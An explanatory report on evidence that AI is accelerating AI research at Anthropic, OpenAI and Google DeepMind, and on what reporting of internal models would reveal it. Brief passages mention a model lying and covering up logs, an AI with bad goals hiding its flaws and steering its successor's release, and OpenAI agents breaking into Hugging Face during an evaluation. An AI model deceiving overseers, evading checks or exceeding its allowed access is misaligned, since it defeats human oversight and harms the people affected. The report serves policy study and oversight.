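When *σ* is zero, the first formula becomes Amdahl's law. When it is exactly 1, the simple square-root version applies. Setting the increase in code to eight gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
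| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift time to other work, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast. If it substitutes well, they code most of the day, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

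Other assumptions matter much more. If coding was only a third of the job before AI, the simple version gives an uplift of exactly 2. If it was half, the uplift is below 2 when the amount of useful code has grown less than fourfold.

AI might write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. But AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa doesn't think the newer models are much wordier, so longer code probably doesn't explain most of that later rise.

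Kwa's colleague Nate Rush was less convinced. If AI writes 1.5 times as much code for the same job and about half of the result is nearly worthless, real output has grown by a factor of about 2.7, which would make the uplift about 1.6.

People who commented on the estimate objected that much of the new code may have nothing to do with research. One suspected that most of it goes into products such as Claude Code and Cowork. Product code doesn't make the next model better. Another commenter, who builds products with agents, could test many more ideas than before but found good ones only about as often. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains were mostly in other jobs. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate research code from product code, so it doesn't show how much of the increase went to research.

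The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. As one commenter put it, someone who doubts that code can replace other work could conclude from the same eightfold increase that researchers are spending too much time on code. People can misjudge what AI does for them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

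Even if the uplift was 2.8, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's model, because the number of chips hasn't changed. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's April statement that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's progress.

### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams on how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic considered gains of several times plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In Greenblatt's model, a fourfold gain in labour alone would make research slightly more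 than twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with "well short of" a doubling.

The answer depends largely on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher. Someone who finishes three tasks in the time of one hasn't tripled the value of their work if the two extra tasks weren't worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial.

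METR also criticised Anthropic's use of survey evidence that month. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of staff who used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

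METR still agreed the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Its doubts about calibration apply as much to staff reports of huge gains as to reassuring ones.

### Tests with a fixed task

Testing models on a fixed task avoids relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these results don't represent real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much the original code can be improved.

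METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey. But the study was a pilot that used one task with a clear goal, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

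Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A Claude model with access to each session's outcome judged the answers. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Good research judgement therefore still came mostly from people, at least in spring 2026, and faster coding doesn't remove that bottleneck.

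OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents completed tasks that researchers gave them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

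The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup. If a researcher's whole job consisted of these tasks, and the ones AI finished took no human time, finishing 23% of them would make the job 1.3 times as fast and finishing 46% would make it almost 1.9 times as fast. In practice, people still have to check the work, and researchers presumably don't give agents tasks they consider hopeless. OpenAI's figures show that the agents improved quickly between March and October, but they don't directly measure how much faster OpenAI's models were improving.

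### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, addressed that question directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models for free. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

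The main public measurement uses Anthropic's capability index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. As with Mythos Preview, many of the benchmarks were also too easy for the newest models.

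Adding Anthropic's newer internal models to its public ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. But the internal models were too far ahead for that explanation. An outsider who tracked every public release could therefore have missed a change in the pace of research.

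In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

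AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower. It covers tasks with clear goals and checkable results, and METR is unsure how well it applies to messier work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

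### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was then making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, and it led them to move their forecasts earlier.

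Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working for this to be true. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in three steps:

- **From capability to software:** More training compute also improves models, and its growth hadn't sped up. Software progress must therefore have more than doubled in pace, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old rate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
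- **From software to labour:** Finding better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which makes it 4 to 9 times as productive.
- **Harder problems:** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. She therefore raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra says fits the estimate of ten surprisingly well. The agreement is weak evidence because such reports have been unreliable. The estimate is also far above Kwa's 2.5 in July and the poll's 4 in March. Researchers may have sped up enormously over the summer, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the model behind the estimate may overstate how much labour a given speed-up requires.

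Tadepalli thinks AI deserves less of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can make use of more experiments, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling labour alone makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute wasn't responsible, but the chips researchers use for experiments are a separate input. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, because if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

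The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of comments begun in 2024) that Anthropic's recent speed-up could simply be the delayed effect of reasoning models. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025, so each company has had one doubling. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't yet good enough.

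This explanation fits the timing, and Epoch AI also linked the industry's earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It is at least partly consistent with METR's view that other factors had a larger role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept Anthropic's progress fast since then. A one-off improvement in training methods could make scores rise at a faster but steady rate, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make that rate keep increasing. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish the two, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

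Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that if more productive researchers doubled the pace of progress without many more chips, computing power isn't as tight a bottleneck as some economists had argued, though it could still become one later. Davidson also concludes that if AI contributed little to the speedup, research must have become easier for some other reason.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

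Google DeepMind is the best example of a company where AI writes most of the code but research has not clearly sped up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports the company's findings, published in October, that AI wrote most of its production code but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment rather than to AI doing research.

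A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on November 29 and covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow unless researchers became more productive. AI could then account for much of each improvement while the overall pace stays the same. Something may also have changed since the company collected its data. But executives have reasons to talk up their technology, and outsiders can check a measured trend more thoroughly than an interview. The October findings therefore deserve more weight for the period they cover.

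*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI sped up Google DeepMind's engineers much less than Anthropic's because Google DeepMind's models were worse at coding and at acting as agents. It adds that its estimate of Google DeepMind's speedup would be too low if most of the staff there were using Anthropic's models. Either way, AI wrote more than half the code at both companies, so the share of code written by AI was a poor guide to the pace of research.

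### Two opposite mistakes

An outsider who judges the speed of research by the speed of shipping can overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose a developer has 100 employees, half working on research and half on products, and AI makes each of them three times as productive. The company then needs only 17 people to keep product work at its old level. The other 83 can do five times as much research work as the original 50 did. In Greenblatt's model, research is then about 2.4 times as fast even without more chips, but outsiders see products arriving at the same rate as before.

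If the company instead keeps its research work at the old level, outsiders see five times as much work go into products, while the models improve no faster than before. Someone who took the launches as a sign of AI R&D automation would be wrong, because the company used the automation on products. Product code can help research by bringing in money for chips, but that takes time.

Developers face the same choice with computing power. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. A developer could have sold that capacity to customers, so heavy internal use can hold back products while it speeds up research. This also makes possible the strategy in *AI 2027*, in which a company keeps its best models for its own research and releases weaker ones.

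In 2026, an acceleration at Anthropic would have been easy to miss from release dates alone. Its top public models came out less often after June than before. During those same months, METR was inside the company collecting evidence that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

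## What reporting would let outsiders stop guessing from release dates?

Outsiders could stop guessing if developers reported the capabilities of their best internal models on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had released anything. Developers usually publish detailed test results only when they launch a model, so a developer that stops releasing models also stops publishing results, just when people begin to wonder how capable its unreleased models are.

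Anthropic's disclosure on December 4, 2026, shows how much a report between launches can add. The company had released Fable 5.2 only 25 days earlier, and its release dates gave no hint that it had a stronger model. Kaplan published scores for three unreleased models, which 凤凰网 lists as 175.8 for the August model, 181.8 for September's and 186.3 for November's. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. The November model therefore led it by 6.9 points, or about six months of progress at Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview, though the company has recalibrated its scale since that period. The September model also beat Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released two months later.

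### Cotra's proposal

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra proposed that developers publish their highest internal scores on tests of hacking, software engineering and autonomy every three months. She thinks launch-day reports might be enough if developers also guaranteed that their internal models weren't much stronger than their public ones.

A fixed date would also make silence easier to interpret. If a report is due on April 1 and doesn't appear, outsiders know the company chose not to publish it. A developer that released no models for six months would still have to publish two reports. If they showed its best internal score rising well above its public model's score, the developer would not be stuck. If the internal score stayed flat, stagnation would be more likely.

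Flat scores can also mean that a test has become too easy. Scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off as models approach full marks. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Cotra doubts that benchmark scores alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm, because even a perfect score on the tests available when she spoke wouldn't have convinced her that a model could threaten the world.

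She would therefore also like developers to report what AI does inside the company, especially the share of pull requests that AI mostly writes and reviews. This is more informative than the share of code written by AI, because it also shows whether human review is still a bottleneck. She would also like them to report staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, the results of any randomised trials, and the most worrying incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. She thinks the clearest sign would be a company finding new insights faster than before, though it would come very late.

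Anthropic has since published a figure close to what Cotra wanted. It says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was below 1% in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, "Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). "Leading" roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

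To build the measure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy judged how much AI had contributed, so the result depends on how well Claude judges its own role. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss easily, and an outsider couldn't have learned about it from release dates.

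### Choosing the wrong number

In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers set limits on their progress based partly on pre-training loss, the measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. Kaplan considers loss useful for research but objects to using it alone. His figures, reported by 凤凰网, show why it would also be a poor way to look for stagnation:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
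|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning was making OpenAI's models much better, but an outsider who saw only the losses of the first three models would have concluded that OpenAI was stuck, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. An outsider could also overestimate progress from losses. In November, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, but their general capability had not accelerated as much.

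Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends a training run. But it could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or lying about the result. Kaplan made this argument about limits on development, but it applies equally to a developer that wants to hide a strong model. He recommends tracking several measures together, including general capability after training and how much AI speeds up research.

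### What developers could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The questions fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Help in telling withholding from stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, shared model families, use of computing power | A lot |
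| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, human review of changes to training code | Some |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, tests of safeguards, signs of misalignment | Little |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, staff access, responses to worrying behaviour | Little |

The most useful question for outsiders is how much internal and public models differ in capability. A large difference would rule out stagnation, and one that lasted for two or three reports in a row would be hard to explain as ordinary testing. Answers to the question about model families could show whether a cheap public model was trained using a stronger unreleased one.

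The question about computing power should be changed slightly to cover only unreleased models, so that outsiders can detect withholding. Charnock and colleagues would ask what share of a developer's internal AI use runs on "internally deployed" models, but their definition includes public models also used for research inside the company. A developer whose staff used only its public model for research could therefore report a high share.

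Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much human experts review changes to the code that trains new models. Only the question about differences from public models directly addresses hidden capability. They gave lower priority to asking how long each internal model had been in use. That makes sense for a list focused on safety, but the answer would let outsiders calculate the lag between internal use and public release instead of reconstructing it years later from executives' remarks.

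Charnock and colleagues prefer separate, regular reports to extra pages in launch documents, which would probably leave out internal work unrelated to the model being launched. A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or after 90 days if nothing had. Without the rule about significant changes, a company could start using a much stronger model the day after a report and say nothing for three months. But nobody has yet defined "significant" precisely. Charnock and colleagues also cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that reports should be longer when capability or risk has risen more, so a developer with little news could mostly confirm its previous report.

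### Why companies object

Developers already publish benchmark scores at launch, and these are not very sensitive. Companies are more reluctant to reveal the pace of their research because they fear alerting competitors or looking slow. Charnock and colleagues add that a rival might speed up its own automation if it learned that another company had moved a lot of computing power to internal research.

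Cotra suggested that companies could give their figures to a third party, which would publish only an industry total. But there are so few frontier developers that people could probably guess which one caused a change in the total. A total could also hide the case that matters most here, in which one company pulls far ahead while the others stay where they were.

Developers could instead report only to the government. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton compare this to a central bank collecting confidential information from financial institutions. Wiblin, who once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, said in the interview that the agency could demand almost any document from any company in the country. Cotra thought this was better than nothing but doubted that a government team of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly and persuade everyone else to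 act on it. If the data were public, a prominent sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan could examine it and announce a change of mind, which might persuade people who ignored official warnings.

Pachocki and Kaplan published their companies' figures despite real commercial objections. But the disclosures were voluntary, and either company could stop if its next figures were less flattering or more valuable to competitors.

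### What laws and companies already require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to report on the risks of using models internally, but neither gives the public much information about unreleased models.

| Report | Who sees it | When | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Everyone | At the release of a frontier model | No |
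| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Yes, if they are above the computing threshold |
| RAISE internal-use summary | New York regulators | Every three months, after the law takes effect in 2027 | Yes, if they are above the same threshold |
| Model report under the EU code | The EU's AI Office | When a developer puts a model on the EU market, with later updates | Not reliably |
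| Anthropic's risk reports | Everyone, with some passages removed | Every three to six months | Yes, including some that Anthropic never plans to release |

The state laws require summaries of catastrophic risk, which might not show how capable a company's unreleased models are. An official could learn that a company considers its internal models safe without learning whether they are slightly or vastly better than the public ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal use a developer should disclose. They suggest that developers publish redacted versions of these summaries, which should take little extra work because they already have to write the originals.

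SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Such a report could reveal a strong internal model to officials, but only after something had gone wrong.

Under the EU's code of practice, a model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and test other models. The AI Office could learn from this that a public model was also used for research inside the company. It is less clear whether the rules cover models that never leave the company. One of the AI Act's recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Companies and regulators could disagree about whether helping to build the next commercial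 model is "essential".

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to what outsiders need. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report covered both Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, with no wide use planned inside or outside the company. Someone who had only Anthropic's release notes wouldn't have known that Model 1 or Model 2 existed.

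The main weakness of these reports is their age. The August report covered events up to July 15, a month before Anthropic published it, and all three internal models in Kaplan's disclosure date from after that cut-off. The previous report had appeared in February. If Anthropic kept to a six-month schedule with a one-month delay, outsiders' latest information would be between one and seven months old. Quarterly reports with the same delay would reduce the maximum to four months. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, its models could improve by about 8 points in seven months or 4.5 points in four. If that pace doubled, even quarterly reports could leave outsiders about 9 points behind.

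Redactions are the other weakness. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its February report, though METR could read them. It later redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when assessing the company's research speed.

### Strong models below the legal threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN reports a clarification that this figure includes both pre-training and post-training.

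Anthropic may still be covered by the laws, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. Mythos and Fable may be above it, while the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. But the duty to report on internal use applies only to a developer's frontier models. If a developer's best internal model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the developer could leave it out of the quarterly summary, even if the model was much stronger than anything on sale.

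The problem could get worse. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single model. The company would still need enormous computing power for experiments and generating training data, but the laws' threshold applies only to the computing power used to train one model.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute") reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. The EU already presumes that models above that figure carry systemic risk. Anthropic's McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. That expectation makes the recommendation more credible,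 though McCandlish can't see competitors' training figures. He also blames the current threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, and wants regulation to take into account what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

### Who checks the reports?

A quarterly score helps only if it is accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, but they think the temptation is weak because regulators can later use written reports against a dishonest company. That seems reasonable for a company in a close race, but it is less reassuring for one that expects its secret lead to become overwhelming within months, before anyone could check its reports.

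Outside evaluators could reduce this problem. In September, Anthropic proposed bringing in evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research led by Claude. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Such evaluators could confirm that a model exists and rerun its tests, even if the company didn't let them publish the details.

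Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking computing records. Each company would log all its computing work, including the chips and hours used, the model involved and whether the work was for customers or research, and then publish the totals. In their example, a company racing ahead uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities, while one that has agreed to slow down uses 20%. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat if companies had strong reasons to hide research, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

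The totals alone wouldn't show whether the research was succeeding. The underlying log could help, because an auditor could use it to find when staff first used a particular model and calculate how long afterward it was released publicly.

### The dispute over delaying release

Better reporting would reveal the gap between released and unreleased capabilities, but developers and some of their critics disagree about whether to let it grow. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a release can make AI more dangerous if the company keeps developing and using the model internally.

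The post raises the worry that an AI with bad goals, or one that serves only a few people, could take over the research that produces its successor and pass those goals on. Safety checks focused on the successor's public release would come too late, because a sufficiently capable model might hide its flaws or influence the release decision. Competitors would also pressure the company to go ahead. Delaying the release does not address the first model's work inside the company, and it leaves the best tools available to fewer people.

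The case for delay is strongest when criminals or terrorists could use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If trusted defenders get the model first, they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The author accepts that a delay would probably reduce the short-term risk from the first models that could help cause a catastrophe. A delay could also keep competitors from using the model to speed up their own research, and the author considers that speedup plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release.

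The longer-term effect of delaying releases is harder to judge. If developers withhold several generations of models and then release one, society faces a large jump in capabilities instead of several smaller ones. The author concludes that delay helps against misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the next few years and is probably harmful after that, but isn't confident about any of this.

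Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Selected partners had about two months to use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity before Anthropic released a comparable general model. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so delaying a public release could not have prevented the break-in.

The author is also wary of laws that make release harder without affecting internal use. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model but not before using one internally. The quarterly internal-use summaries don't have this problem. Public reports on a fixed schedule would go further, since they could tell people about an unreleased model without requiring its release. But the author thinks people need access to a model to understand its true capabilities, so these reports would be a partial substitute at best.

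If a model is close to automating AI research, the author would have the company release it publicly before using it for its own research, which reverses the usual order. 凤凰网 reports a milder idea from Anthropic's Amodei: waiting a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve AI capabilities. This would give the company time to test the model before it could influence its successor. Either rule would require someone to check when internal research with the model began, and Dean and Larsen suggest that computing logs could help.
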